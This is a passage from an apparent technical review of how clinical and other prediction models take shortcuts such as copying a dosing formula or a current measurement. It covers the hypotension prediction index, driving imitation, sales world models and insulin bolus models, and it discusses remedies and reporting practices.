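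The index varies widely at a pressure of 75, so it is not an exact function of pressure. But this variation is useful only if it improves the prediction, and the AUCs show no improvement. Davies and colleagues did find a 7.6% advantage for the index on another measure, which counts how many cases it classifies better than pressure does. Pressure is a good baseline because current pressure helps predict later pressure, and anaesthetists already have it on the monitor. The 82% is hard to compare with an alarm's error rate, because it applies to readings of exactly 72, the mildest that such an alarm covers. In Mulder and colleagues' study, about two-thirds of the index's alarms at its default setting were also false.

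Davies and colleagues also deny that training taught the index to expect hypotension whenever the pressure is below 75. But Enevoldsen and Vistisen quote a passage from the original paper about how the training examples were chosen, and it describes the selection they criticise.

The best evidence in favour of the index comes from its pop-up alert, which appears only after the value has stayed at 85 or more for 40 seconds. Rellum, Noteboom and colleagues (2025), in *The hypotension prediction index versus mean arterial pressure in predicting intraoperative hypotension*, compared it with pressure alarms in 91 patients who had 448 hypotensive events. Hypotension followed 55.6% of pop-ups but only 27.3% of alarms that sounded as soon as the pressure fell below 72. With the same 40-second delay, hypotension followed 50.2% of pressure alarms, so the delay accounted for about four-fifths of the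 pop-up's advantage. Current monitors do not offer this delay for pressure alarms, so Rellum and colleagues still see a practical case for the pop-up.

| | Index | Pressure alone |
|---|---|---|
| AUC within 5 minutes (Mulder and colleagues) | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| AUC at 5 minutes, without the original selection (Davies and colleagues) | 0.923 | 0.932 |
| Alarms followed by hypotension (Mulder and colleagues) | 31.9% | 32.9% |
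| Immediate alarms followed by hypotension (Rellum and colleagues) | 30.6% | 27.3% |
| Alarms after 40 seconds followed by hypotension (Rellum and colleagues) | 55.6% | 50.2% |

The pressure alarms in the table all use a threshold of 72 mmHg.

*Hypotension prediction index to predict hemodynamic instability related to renal replacement therapy* (2026) found an even closer link in intensive-care patients on dialysis. Their pressure was already near or below 65 when the index exceeded 85. It averaged 63.4 at correct alarms, which means many of those alarms came when the pressure was already low.

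Together, these studies are good evidence that the index works much like a pressure threshold in the low 70s, but weaker evidence that the selection of examples caused this. Current pressure predicts hypotension well even without the selection, so a model trained on every reading might also have relied on it heavily. Enevoldsen and Vistisen suspect that the selection made the model less likely to learn anything else, because below 75 the other features could only make a perfect prediction worse. To test this, someone would have to retrain the index on unselected data.

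The index's label is a real later event, whereas a dose model's label is the output of a formula. The closest equivalent in diabetes would be a low-glucose alarm whose developers took all their examples without a low from periods when glucose stayed above 100 mg/dL. Such an alarm would learn that any reading below 100 leads to a low. In the index's data, as in the OhioT1DM bolus data, a preprocessing rule determined which examples were used for training and tied an input more closely to the label.

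### Whether using the index helps patients

An index that adds no information beyond the blood pressure itself could still help patients if its alarms make staff act earlier. Even an accurate index would not help if the treatment it prompts does not improve outcomes.

*Impact of hypotension prediction index-guided management on intraoperative hypotension and postoperative outcomes* (Ripollés-Melchor, Zorrilla-Vaca and colleagues, 2025) combined eight randomised trials with 1,534 patients having major abdominal surgery. Care guided by the index reduced the time patients spent with low blood pressure by about 20 minutes in the seven trials that measured it. Across the four trials that reported outcomes after surgery, with 1,310 patients, there was no clear difference in complications, deaths or length of stay. The odds ratio for acute kidney injury was 0.85, with a 95% interval from 0.64 to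 1.13, so the data are compatible with a useful benefit or a small harm. Staff knew which patients had the index, which makes the results on low blood pressure less reliable.

One trial supplied 917 of those 1,310 patients. *Beyond the numbers* (Passos, Melo and colleagues, 2026) points out that the trial's published report lacks detailed figures on how much hypotension each group had. Readers therefore can't tell whether the index failed to prevent hypotension or whether preventing it did not protect the kidneys. The group treated with the index also received more drugs to raise blood pressure, which may themselves affect the kidneys.

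Smaller trials have had mixed results. *Year in Review 2025* describes a pilot trial in lung surgery in which the index reduced hypotension. Kidney injury occurred in 5 of 75 patients in the index group and 3 of 71 in the other group, too few cases to show a difference either way. In *The Effect of Using Hypotension Prediction Index to Reduce Intraoperative Hypotension*, a trial of 100 women having planned caesarean sections, the index group had less hypotension and less nausea and vomiting, a benefit patients would notice. But the index group was monitored with a finger cuff that tracks the pressure waveform, while the control group had ordinary non-invasive monitoring, so the better monitoring may explain some of the benefit.

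Preventing low pressure may also matter less than the earlier associations suggested. In *Proactive vs Reactive Treatment of Hypotension During Surgery* (2025), a trial that did not test the index, doctors set pressure goals according to each patient's risk of hypotension. Six months later, these patients' disability scores averaged 17.7, compared with 18.2 under standard care, a difference chance could easily explain.

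None of this shows whether the index is better than a pressure alarm with a higher threshold. Two trials compare them directly. *Comparison of a mean arterial pressure alarm to the hypotension prediction index*, a protocol published by Mulder, Florax and colleagues in 2026, describes randomising 142 patients to an alarm that sounds when the index is above 85 or one that sounds when pressure is below 72. Part of the screen is covered so staff do not know which alarm they are hearing. Tundra Space's *Comparison Bewteen Intraoperative HPI vs. High Mean Arterial Pressure Threshold* lists a similar trial of 100 patients in Taiwan, with a pressure threshold of 73 and the same treatment protocol in both groups.

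### Driving models that continue what the car is already doing

One way to build a self-driving car is to train a model on recordings of human drivers. The model receives camera images and information about the car's motion, and learns to predict what the driver did next. Most of the time, drivers continue what they were doing. Suppose the recordings contain ten readings a second, and a driver presses or releases the brake once every ten seconds. A model that repeats the previous action is right 99% of the time, but it never starts to brake on its own.

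De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine described this problem in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019), using the example of a car with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. A model that can see the light may learn to brake when it is on, while a model that can't see it has to learn from the pedestrian in the road. They tested the idea in video games and simple control tasks by showing the model its previous action. With this extra information, the model still predicted held-out demonstrations well but tended to perform worse when it acted on its own, so the problem did not show up in its error on recorded actions.

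A driving model can take a related shortcut by extending the car's current path. Li, Yu and colleagues examined this in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (2024), using nuScenes, a public dataset of recorded drives. The usual test is open-loop, meaning that the model never controls the car. It plans a path for the next three seconds, and researchers measure how far that path is from the one the human driver took. A small network with no camera input, given little more than the car's motion and whether it was about to turn, scored about as well as elaborate systems that used cameras. Roughly three-quarters of the dataset consists of driving straight ahead, where extending the current motion works well.

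The researchers also changed one input at a time. In a camera-based system that also received the car's speed, degrading the images had little effect on the planned path, but changing the speed altered it considerably. So the shortcut appeared in a system with cameras as well as in the network without them.

This finding depends on the test as much as on the models. In a closed-loop test, the model drives a simulated car and must deal with the results of its own actions, so a model that only continues the current motion soon fails. Such simulations take a lot of computing, and by 2025 researchers were looking for ways to get some of the same information from recordings. *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a test that generates camera images from positions and headings the recorded car never had, to check whether a model can recover after drifting off course. The results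 agreed with closed-loop simulation better than those of earlier open-loop tests did.

In diabetes, the closest parallel is a forecasting model that extends the recent glucose trend and ignores insulin and meals. Dose models for hospital infusions could have the same problem, because staff often leave the rate unchanged and a model could score well by repeating it. The previous bolus predicts the next one much less well, so a bolus model would score less well by copying it.

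The remedies also differ. The dashboard light is a result of braking and never a reason for it, so removing it from the driving model's inputs can help, but a dose model needs carbohydrate as an input.

### Sales forecasts for prices nobody has charged

A shop's sales records resemble a patient's dose records. Merchants often choose prices and promotions because they expect a busy week, and the records show sales only under the plans they chose. *Testing World Models on Actions They Have Never Seen* (Iyer, November 2026) tests whether models trained on such records can predict the effect of other plans. The study includes 2,853 fitted models.

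The main experiment used simulated shops because a simulator can give the correct sales for any plan. Each simulated world had 18 shops selling 20 items over 260 weeks. Merchants offered temporary price cuts of 10 to 40%. In some worlds they placed these at random, and in others they favoured weeks of high demand to varying degrees. The models learned from the first 252 weeks and forecast the last eight, both under the merchants' own plan and under eight plans that Iyer had kept out of training:

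- every planned cut deepened to 50% or to 60% (two plans)
- the regular price raised or lowered by 5% or 10% for the whole period (four plans)
- promotions moved to the quietest weeks
- no promotions or cuts at all

Iyer compared three kinds of model. The world model is a neural network that keeps a running summary of each item's state and updates it based on the planned actions. LightGBM combines many decision trees. The log-linear model is a simple regression, long used by retailers, in which a price cut multiplies sales according to a fixed curve.

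The simulated customers responded to price cuts in one of three ways. From Iyer's formulas, a cut multiplies sales by these amounts:

| World | 20% cut | 40% cut | 60% cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-linear | 1.75 | 3.59 | 9.88 |
| Bent | 1.75 | 1.94 | 2.00 |
| Kinked | 1.20 | 1.60 | 1.60 |

The log-linear and bent worlds have the same gain from a 20% price cut but very different gains from a 60% cut. Since the merchants never cut prices by more than 40%, a model's prediction for a 60% cut depends on the curve it assumes. In the bent world, the log-linear model predicted 16.8 times the true gain from a 60% cut. LightGBM predicted only a tenth of the true gain from a 60% cut, because decision trees predict no further change beyond the range of their training data.

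The models also confused temporary price cuts with lasting changes in the regular price. Customers respond strongly to temporary cuts but only weakly to lasting changes. In the log-linear world, a 10% cut raises sales by 30% if it is temporary and by about 5% if it is lasting. Without a record of the regular price, the world model treated the lasting cut as temporary and predicted 6.4 times the true gain. This confusion alone would produce a prediction of about 5.6 times the true gain.

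### When a better forecast goes with a worse answer

Iyer scored each prediction by dividing the model's predicted change in sales under a new plan by the true change, and measuring how far the logarithm of this ratio was from zero. An error of 0 is perfect, and an error of 0.69 means the prediction is off by a factor of two. A prediction in the wrong direction gets an error of 3, the same as being off by a factor of 20.

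Across all 25 versions of the models, those that forecast sales better under the merchants' own plans also tended to do better on new plans, with rank correlations from 0.32 to 0.66. This mostly reflects differences between kinds of model, such as LightGBM's advantage over the world model. Among versions of the world model alone, the correlation could be negative. It was −0.69 in bent worlds where merchants fairly often chose busy weeks, so versions that forecast better under the merchants' own plans tended to do worse on new ones. Iyer's explanation is that the better forecasters had learned the most from the merchants' plans, including, wrongly, that price cuts cause all the extra sales of a busy week.

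The reversal was not consistent. When merchants in the bent world followed demand even more closely, the correlation was −0.05, which is almost no link. The safer conclusion is that forecast accuracy is an unreliable way to choose between versions of the same model.

### The price rules

Iyer then built some knowledge about prices into the models. In the world model, the price can affect sales only through a multiplier m:

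log m = a₁(1 − e^(−c/b)) − a₂ log(1 − c) − γ log(r/p̄)

Here c is the temporary cut as a fraction of the regular price, r is the regular price, and p̄ is the item's usual price. The model learns a₁, a₂, b and γ, which must all be positive. The first two terms grow with the cut, so a deeper cut can never reduce sales. The first levels off while the second keeps rising, and the data determine their balance. The last term gives a lasting price change a separate effect. The rest of the network does not receive the prices, so it can't learn a price effect that breaks these rules.

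The other models received equivalent rules. These are the median errors on new plans:

| Model | Log-linear world | Bent world | Kinked world |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | 1.06 | 1.39 | 0.92 |
| World model with the regular price | 1.65 | 2.14 | 1.87 |
| World model with the price rules | 0.39 | 0.27 | 0.30 |
| LightGBM | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.72 |
| LightGBM with the price rules | 0.82 | 0.59 | 0.49 |
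| Log-linear model | 0.82 | 1.22 | 0.76 |
| Log-linear model with the price rules | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.40 |

Supplying the regular price without the rules made the world model worse, because it then predicted almost no change in sales when that price changed. With the rules, its typical error in the bent world fell from a factor of four to about 1.3. But the simple log-linear model was even more accurate wherever its curve could match the truth, so most of the improvement came from the rules. The world model was best only in the kinked world, where neither set of rules could reproduce the true curve. It beat the log-linear model in 36 of 40 such worlds. Removing the part of the network that updates the state over time made no material difference.

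The improvement was smaller on real sales records. Iyer removed all price cuts deeper than 30% from the training data and tested the models on them. On a dataset of 77 shops, the rules lowered the world model's error for deep cuts without other promotion from 0.63 to 0.56, measured as total error relative to total sales. LightGBM without the rules had a lower error, 0.53. On another dataset, the improvement could have been due to chance. The rules did not help with lasting price changes or with deep cuts that came with a display or an advertisement.

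Iyer added the price rules after seeing the first results, but wrote down each change to the plan before the runs it covered. The 40 kinked worlds also share one design, so they do not count as 40 different markets. Iyer has not run this test on driving, which would require a simulator or recorded interventions to provide the right answers.

These models predict sales, not prices, so they resemble glucose forecasters more than dose models. They can't copy the merchant's pricing plan, but they can attribute to the price an effect that came from the merchant's reasons for setting it. A forecaster trained on data from an automated insulin system makes much the same error when it learns that extra insulin comes before higher glucose.

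### The simulated dosing world

Iyer also repeated the experiment with a simulated drug, following 360 patients for 260 days. The severity of each patient's illness varied from day to day. Greater severity lowered the patient's daily response, and the drug raised it by an amount that depended on how much of the drug had built up over several days. Half of each dose was gone after three days. Doctors gave doses of 10 to 40% of the maximum. In some simulations they dosed at random, and in others they gave more to sicker patients. The models' inputs did not include severity.

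The next table shows the change each model predicted when the planned doses rose to 60% of the maximum, divided by the true change. A perfect model would score 1, and a negative score means the model predicted a change in the wrong direction. The right-hand column is for doctors whose doses followed severity fairly closely.

| Model | Doses at random | Doses follow severity |
|---|---|---|
| World model | 2.88 | −2.19 |
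| World model with dose rules | 0.39 | 0.05 |
| World model with dose rules and drug level | 1.27 | 0.12 |
| LightGBM | 0.13 | −2.96 |
| LightGBM with dose rules | 0.15 | −0.73 |
| Log-linear model | 1.39 | −1.43 |
| Log-linear model with dose rules | 0.34 | 0.00 |

When doses followed severity, all three models without rules predicted that a higher dose would make patients worse. Larger doses were associated with poorer responses in the records because sicker patients received them.

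The dose rules, which Iyer carried over from the price rules, corrected the direction for two of the three models, but those two then predicted almost no effect from the dose. In the log-linear model, for example, the data point to a negative effect, but the rule doesn't allow one, so the estimate ends up at zero, the closest allowed value. A glucose forecaster with a rule that insulin must never raise glucose could likewise pass a test of direction while predicting almost no change from a larger dose.

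Iyer then replaced the daily dose with the accumulated drug level, which plays the same role as insulin on board. This helped the world model a good deal when doses were random. When doses depended on severity, the model predicted only 12 to 32% of the true gain, even with the rules, because it had no information about why the doctors had chosen each dose.

This failure comes from a missing cause, the severity of the illness, rather than from copying a formula. For recorded boluses, by contrast, a model usually receives the carbohydrate and glucose values that determined the dose. The simulated doctors' choices are more like overrides made before unrecorded exercise, or hospital doses based on something the clinician saw at the bedside.

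## Training a model that does not fall back on the formula

To prevent a model from copying the dosing formula, a developer can change what it predicts, which inputs it receives, what physiology its equations contain, or which doses are in the data. The first two changes only affect how well the model uses existing records, while the last two add information about insulin from established physiology or new observations.

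### Predicting glucose and searching for the dose

A model can forecast glucose for many possible doses instead of predicting the dose, and software can then choose the dose with the best forecast. The training label is then a sensor reading rather than a formula's output, so the model can't copy the formula directly. But the formula still determined which doses appear in the training data. The model can therefore get insulin's effect wrong, and the software will choose doses based on that error, as happened with the networks tested by Prendin and colleagues and by Lee and colleagues.

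A model that forecasts glucose has an advantage over one that predicts the dose when some doses vary at random. Suppose software adds or subtracts half a unit at each meal, with the usual sensitivity of 50 mg/dL per unit and noise of 40 mg/dL. The forecasting model's estimate of insulin's effect approaches 50 mg/dL per unit as the boluses accumulate. A dose model trained on squared error would still make only 28% of the correct change in dose when the glucose target changes, however many boluses it trained on. To reach 90%, the random changes would need a standard deviation of 2.4 units, which would be dangerous for a 5-unit bolus.

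Wu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Agentifying Patient Dynamics within LLMs through Interacting with Clinical World Model*, took a similar approach to sepsis. They argue that models trained on hospital records to choose treatments mainly learn what clinicians did. From 20,092 intensive-care stays, they built a model that predicts how a patient will respond to different amounts of fluid and of drugs that raise blood pressure. They let three general-purpose language models query it before choosing a treatment. The results were inconsistent. One model's estimated treatment value fell from 8.17 to 4.05, while another's rose from 8.32 to 8.78, and the rate of overdosing rose slightly in all three.

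Wu and colleagues conclude that language models need training to use such predictions. Their trained system scored better than the alternatives on past records, but no patient has yet been treated on its advice. The response model may also have been wrong about treatments that clinicians rarely chose, and its published accuracy figures do not cover those separately. One stage of the training brings back the original problem, because the system learns from worked examples in which it proposes treatments, checks the predicted responses and then selects the treatment the clinician gave. A later stage of reinforcement learning can move it away from those choices.

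### Learning an adjustment to the formula

Another option is to keep the formula and train a model only to adjust its result:

dose = formula's dose + learned adjustment

*Advanced Hybrid Automated Insulin Delivery System* (2025) describes a system built this way, except that its adjustment comes from a fixed table based on the glucose trend and the person's sensitivity factor. A learned adjustment could replace the table.

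This design makes the model's contribution visible, because the adjustment is always zero if the model has learned nothing beyond the formula. In an ordinary dose model, a high overall fit can hide that lack of learning. The developer can also limit the adjustment. With a limit of 1 unit, a bad adjustment changes this patient's glucose by at most about 50 mg/dL.

The label still matters. If the model learns the difference between the recorded dose and the formula's, it learns why people override the calculator, including habits that have nothing to do with insulin's effect. A label based on the outcome is more useful:

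adjustment = recorded dose − formula's dose + (glucose reached − target) / sensitivity factor

For the patient whose accepted dose of 5.4 units left glucose at 160 instead of 110, this correctly gives 0 + 50/50 = 1 unit. A single label is noisy, so the adjustment should come from the average over many similar meals.

The label depends on the clinician's sensitivity factor. If one unit lowers glucose by 40, the extra unit brings it to 120, and the remaining error will show up after later meals. If one unit lowers glucose by 100, the extra unit brings it to 60, which is dangerously low. Adjusting in small steps is therefore safer than adjusting all at once. Cai and colleagues cite several older methods that do this, changing the dose or the calculator's settings from day to day according to the glucose that followed.

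### Independent labels for diagnoses

For diagnoses, a developer can replace the formula's labels with clinicians' own judgements. Schamoni, Lindner and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Implicit Expert Knowledge for Non-Circular Machine Learning in Sepsis Prediction*, did this in the Mannheim intensive care unit where Hagmann and colleagues later tested their method for finding defining inputs. Senior doctors recorded every day whether each patient had sepsis, with instructions to use their own expertise and not apply the guidelines strictly. The dataset covers 620 patients, 200 of whom developed sepsis.

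A second doctor also assessed 127 of the patients. The doctors' agreement was 0.94, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Their agreement with Sepsis-3 labels computed from the records was only 0.34 on a similar scale. A model that predicts the computed labels well may therefore predict these doctors' sepsis diagnoses poorly.

Schamoni and colleagues' best model predicted the doctors' diagnosis of sepsis 8 to 12 hours ahead with an AUC of 0.817, and a simple linear model reached 0.808. Sepsis-3 gives points for low platelets and high creatinine, but in the linear model, high platelets and low creatinine raised the predicted risk. The researchers warn that the model's weights are hard to interpret because the inputs are correlated, but these two weights are good evidence that the model had not simply learned the Sepsis-3 definition.

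This remedy takes senior doctors' time, which limits the size of the dataset. The labels also depend partly on the inputs, because the doctors saw the same laboratory results and knew the guidelines. Only three doctors, all from one unit, took part in the agreement test, so some of their agreement may reflect shared habits. For insulin, the equivalent would be to ask specialists for a dose without showing them the calculator's recommendation. Many would probably calculate the dose with the same formula, so the remedy suits diagnoses better than doses.

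### Forecasting the measurements first

If the official definition matters, a model can forecast the measurements and ordinary software can apply the definition to them. Hagmann and colleagues had suggested this approach, and *Early Prediction of Causes (not Effects) in Healthcare* (Staniek, Fracarolli and colleagues, 2024) tested it on two large American intensive-care databases. The model used 24 hours of records to forecast about 100 measurements and treatments over the next 24 hours. Software then computed the SOFA score, the Sepsis-3 label and another severity score from the forecasts.

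They compared this with a model trained to predict the SOFA score directly. The average squared errors were:

| Database | Forecast the measurements, then score | Predict the score directly |
|---|---|---|
| eICU | 2.29 | 2.67 |
| MIMIC-III | 2.70 | 2.59 |

So forecasting first loses little or no accuracy. It also lets clinicians see which measurement is expected to cross a threshold and lets hospitals change the definition without retraining the model. The main difficulty is missing data. When the researchers divided the records into hours, about 90% of the values were missing. If nobody had measured an organ's function, they set its score to zero, as if the organ were healthy. The results are therefore weak evidence about patients whose doctors did not order the tests.

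Staniek and colleagues' claim that applying the definition to forecasts leaves no room for shortcut learning is true only of the final step, because the forecasts themselves can still reflect clinicians' habits. They tested this indirectly by raising the doses of three heart and blood-pressure drugs in the model while keeping everything else the same. The significant changes they report were all in other treatments. With more dobutamine, for example, the model predicted less amiodarone, a drug for irregular heartbeats. They report no significant change in blood pressure, even though one of the three drugs, norepinephrine, is given to raise it. The model seems to have learned more about which drugs doctors prescribe together than about what the drugs do.

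### Withholding the formula's inputs

The most obvious way to stop a model from copying a formula is to remove the formula's inputs. This can work when the aim is to find new signs of a disease. Without bilirubin, a model has to predict liver failure from other evidence, although it may find little.

Removing the formula's inputs from the model is usually a mistake for insulin. Suppose a patient with a carbohydrate ratio of 12 g per unit eats either a 24 g snack or a 96 g dinner, equally often, with glucose at 110 mg/dL. The right doses are 2 and 8 units. A model without the carbohydrate input will tend to recommend the average, 5 units, for both. After the snack, the 3 extra units would lower glucose by 150 mg/dL, which could be fatal. Removing insulin on board as an input would also let doses accumulate.

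A safer way to remove information is to replace the history of boluses with a single figure for insulin on board. This makes the carbohydrate ratio harder to infer but keeps the information needed to avoid overdosing. It does not help if the ratio is constant, so the developer still needs the tests described earlier.

### Building in the direction of insulin's effect

Knowledge of physiology can make up for information missing from the records. The mildest way to use it is to convert each bolus and meal into a curve of gradual absorption. This was enough for the patient in Prendin and colleagues' study, but Ibrahim and colleagues' larger test showed that it often isn't. A stronger approach is to require the model to predict lower glucose after more insulin and higher glucose after more carbohydrate.

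Cai and colleagues built this requirement into a Gaussian process, a statistical model that bases its predictions on similar past cases. Theirs predicts the change in glucose over the next 15 minutes as a straight-line function of recent glucose, dose and carbohydrate, plus a sum of smooth bumps centred on the training cases. The bumps allow for complicated patterns, but they could also make predicted glucose rise with insulin. To prevent this, training must keep the straight line's slope for insulin, aᵤ, below a limit:

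aᵤ < −√(Σαᵢ²) × √N × σ²e^(−1/2) / ℓ

N is the number of training cases, αᵢ is the weight of bump i, σ² is the bumps' height and ℓ is their width along the dose axis. The right-hand side is an upper bound on how steeply the bumps can rise together. If the line falls faster than that, more insulin always lowers the prediction. A matching rule applies to carbohydrate.

The rule is stricter than necessary, because the bumps never all rise at their maximum rate at once. Training can satisfy the rule by flattening the bumps, which makes the model less flexible. The guarantee also covers only one step from a given glucose history, while a forecast after a meal combines eight steps.

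For each decision, software looks for the dose with the best two-hour forecast, with heavier penalties for low glucose than for high. It also penalises large departures from the last dose for the same meal. Cai and colleagues compared this method with the standard calculator in ten virtual adults, with errors of up to 30% in the carbohydrate counts. The calculator set the doses for two days, and each method then had two days of its own. These are the median percentages of time between 70 and 180 mg/dL:

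| Simulated condition | Standard calculator | Constrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct basal insulin | 85.9 | 90.1 |
| Correct basal insulin, one skipped and one extra meal | 86.1 | 89.8 |
| Basal insulin 20% too low | 71.7 | 84.7 |
| Basal insulin 10% too high | 89.8 | 89.4 |

The constrained model helped most when the basal insulin was too low. When the basal insulin was correct, the model's gain in time in range was about 4 percentage points, with almost no low glucose under either method. Cai and colleagues call the calculator virtually optimal because it had each virtual patient's exact carbohydrate ratio and sensitivity factor. But its target was a fairly high 140 mg/dL, and giving 10% more basal insulin raised its time in range to 89.8%, though with slightly more low glucose. A lower target might have removed much of the model's advantage.

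They also ran the method on the records of 95 hospital patients, without giving anyone the recommended doses. In the patients with type 2 diabetes, the constraints reduced the average error in forecasts of glucose after meals from 41.3 to 34.2 mg/dL. This suggests that physiological rules can improve accuracy when there are only a few days of data. In the patients with type 1 diabetes, the recommended boluses differed from the physicians' by 1.24 units on average, and 65% were within 20% of the physicians' doses. This agreement is hard to interpret because the hospital served similar meals every day and the method is designed to stay close to the previous dose. Simply repeating that dose might have agreed with the physicians about as often, but the study doesn't include that comparison.

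A rule about direction also says nothing about size. In Iyer's simulated drug study, similar rules removed the wrong direction but left some models predicting almost no effect. *Interventional Flow Matching* addresses this by penalising responses outside a chosen range:

penalty = max(0, lower limit − response) + max(0, response − upper limit)

Suppose the limits on the response to one unit of insulin are −80 and −10 mg/dL. A response of −50 has no penalty, zero has a penalty of 10, and a rise of 5 has a penalty of 15, so the model can't avoid the penalty by ignoring insulin. However, the limits apply to the model's response at each moment, not to the total effect of a dose, and the reported results come only from simulated patients. If the data are strongly misleading, the estimate may also settle near the closest limit, and the developer's choice of that limit then largely determines the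 result.

### Hybrid models

A hybrid model combines physiological equations with neural networks. The equations describe how quickly glucose and insulin move through the body, and the networks replace or adjust the uncertain parts. The equations are meant to keep the predicted effects of insulin and food in the right direction.

Zou, Levine and colleagues (2024), in *Hybrid² Neural ODE Causal Modeling and an Application to Glycemic Response*, found that models trained only on forecast error often fail to predict which of several choices would raise a patient's glucose most. They used records of 143 exercise sessions from 78 people with type 1 diabetes and trained models to predict glucose for the next 30 minutes. They then gave each model three options, such as eating 0, 50 or 100 g of carbohydrate, and checked whether it could identify which would lead to the highest glucose. Most of the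 hybrid models and ordinary neural networks trained only on forecast error did no better than guessing, which would be wrong 67% of the time. One hybrid predicted that eating nothing would raise glucose the most.

That hybrid kept the physiological model's structure of which variables affect which, but let neural networks learn the size and direction of each effect. Since people often take insulin when they eat, the networks could attribute the fall in glucose to the food. Zou and colleagues reproduced the problem with artificial data in which one input raised the outcome and a second lowered it, with the second input always about 1.5 times the first. Even in this simple system, the flexible models confused the two effects.

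Their remedy was to train on two kinds of error at once:

total error = (1 − α) × forecast error + α × ranking error

The ranking error is high when the model picks the wrong option from a set whose order is known. With α at 0.1, the hybrid that had favoured eating nothing chose 100 g, which was correct. Across the models, ranking mistakes became much less common as α increased, and the hybrids' forecasts stayed about as accurate over a wide range of values. With α at 1, the models learned only the rankings, and their forecasts became less accurate.

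Improvement on the main test was expected because it used the same kinds of comparison as the training. In a harder test, Zou and colleagues trained the models on changes in food or insulin alone, then asked them to compare different insulin doses for the same 45 g of carbohydrate. Most models still improved. When 5 to 20% of the training rankings were wrong, training with them was better than training without rankings, though giving them too much weight could make the models worse. However, rankings contain no information about the size of an effect.

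Meir, Linial and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Hybrid Mechanistic Models for Robust Estimation of Time-Dependent Intervention Outcomes*, warn of another failure, in which the model gradually comes to rely on its neural network instead of its physiological equations during training. When a patient's physiological parameters are unknown, they first train a network on simulated data to estimate them. They then freeze that network and train others to correct the equations' errors. In tests on a pendulum and on the anaesthetic propofol, this worked better than either equations or neural networks alone, especially in unfamiliar conditions. However, the method assumes that doses were planned in advance and did not depend on the patient's response. Insulin boluses break this assumption whenever the calculator uses current glucose.

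### Changing the doses in the data

The small random changes suggested earlier as a test are also the most direct remedy, because they show what insulin does to this patient. Collecting the 256 or so boluses needed for a useful estimate would take about 85 days at three a day. A developer can reduce the burden by using ordinary records to learn everything else, such as typical glucose patterns, and using the randomised boluses only to estimate insulin's effect.

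Records from automated systems cost less to collect and include many insulin changes away from meals. But these systems give more insulin when glucose rises, which can make insulin appear to raise glucose. To avoid this problem, Zou and colleagues chose people whose pumps did not adjust insulin automatically. Automated records would be much more useful if the system occasionally made a small random change to the dose and logged it.

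Developers can try any dose in a simulator, including dangerous ones, but they often use the standard formula there too. *Personalised Insulin Adjustment with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) and *Flexible Blood Glucose Control* (2025) describe simulations in which a bolus calculator sets mealtime doses. A developer could just as easily draw the doses at random, independently of the meal. However, simulated patients may respond differently from real ones. Further training on real records can correct for some of that difference, but if a formula set the real doses, this training can also undo what the model learned about insulin. Freezing the part of the model that represents insulin's effect, or continuing to mix in simulated examples, might prevent this.

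### Keeping the formula

A copy of a well-tuned formula may be safe. In Cai and colleagues' simulation, the standard calculator kept glucose in range about 86 to 90% of the time unless the basal insulin was too low. But if the formula is good enough to copy, using it directly is better. It takes almost no computation, a clinician can check every term, and it behaves predictably on unusual inputs. If the sensitivity factor is right, it also responds correctly to a new target, while a network trained on its doses may not.

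Poor results from the formula may come from a setting that is easy to fix. The patient who settled at 160 needed a carbohydrate ratio of 10 instead of 12. If a model estimates this ratio from glucose readings after many meals, the clinician has one number to review instead of having to trust a replacement calculator for every dose. Replacing the calculator is most justified where the formula has no term for something important, such as recent exercise. Even then, a fair comparison uses a formula whose settings are up to date.

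### What a developer should report

- Which formula, protocol or earlier model produced the training doses, and how often and by how much people departed from it in the examples actually used.
- The number of separate boluses, and how much the dose varied among similar situations.
- The errors of the formula, a simple regression, the full model and the same model without the target glucose, with overrides shown separately.
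- How much the recommended dose changes when only the target changes, at each time horizon, compared with the change expected from the patient's sensitivity to insulin.
- For a model that searches through glucose forecasts, the direction and size of the predicted response to insulin and carbohydrate, including for doses the formula would not have given, and how the correct response was established.
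- Any physiological rules, dose limits or penalties for departing from a previous dose, with results from tests that these do not automatically satisfy.
- Time in range and time below 70 mg/dL compared with a well-tuned formula, stating whether the results come from simulation, past records or patients who received the doses.
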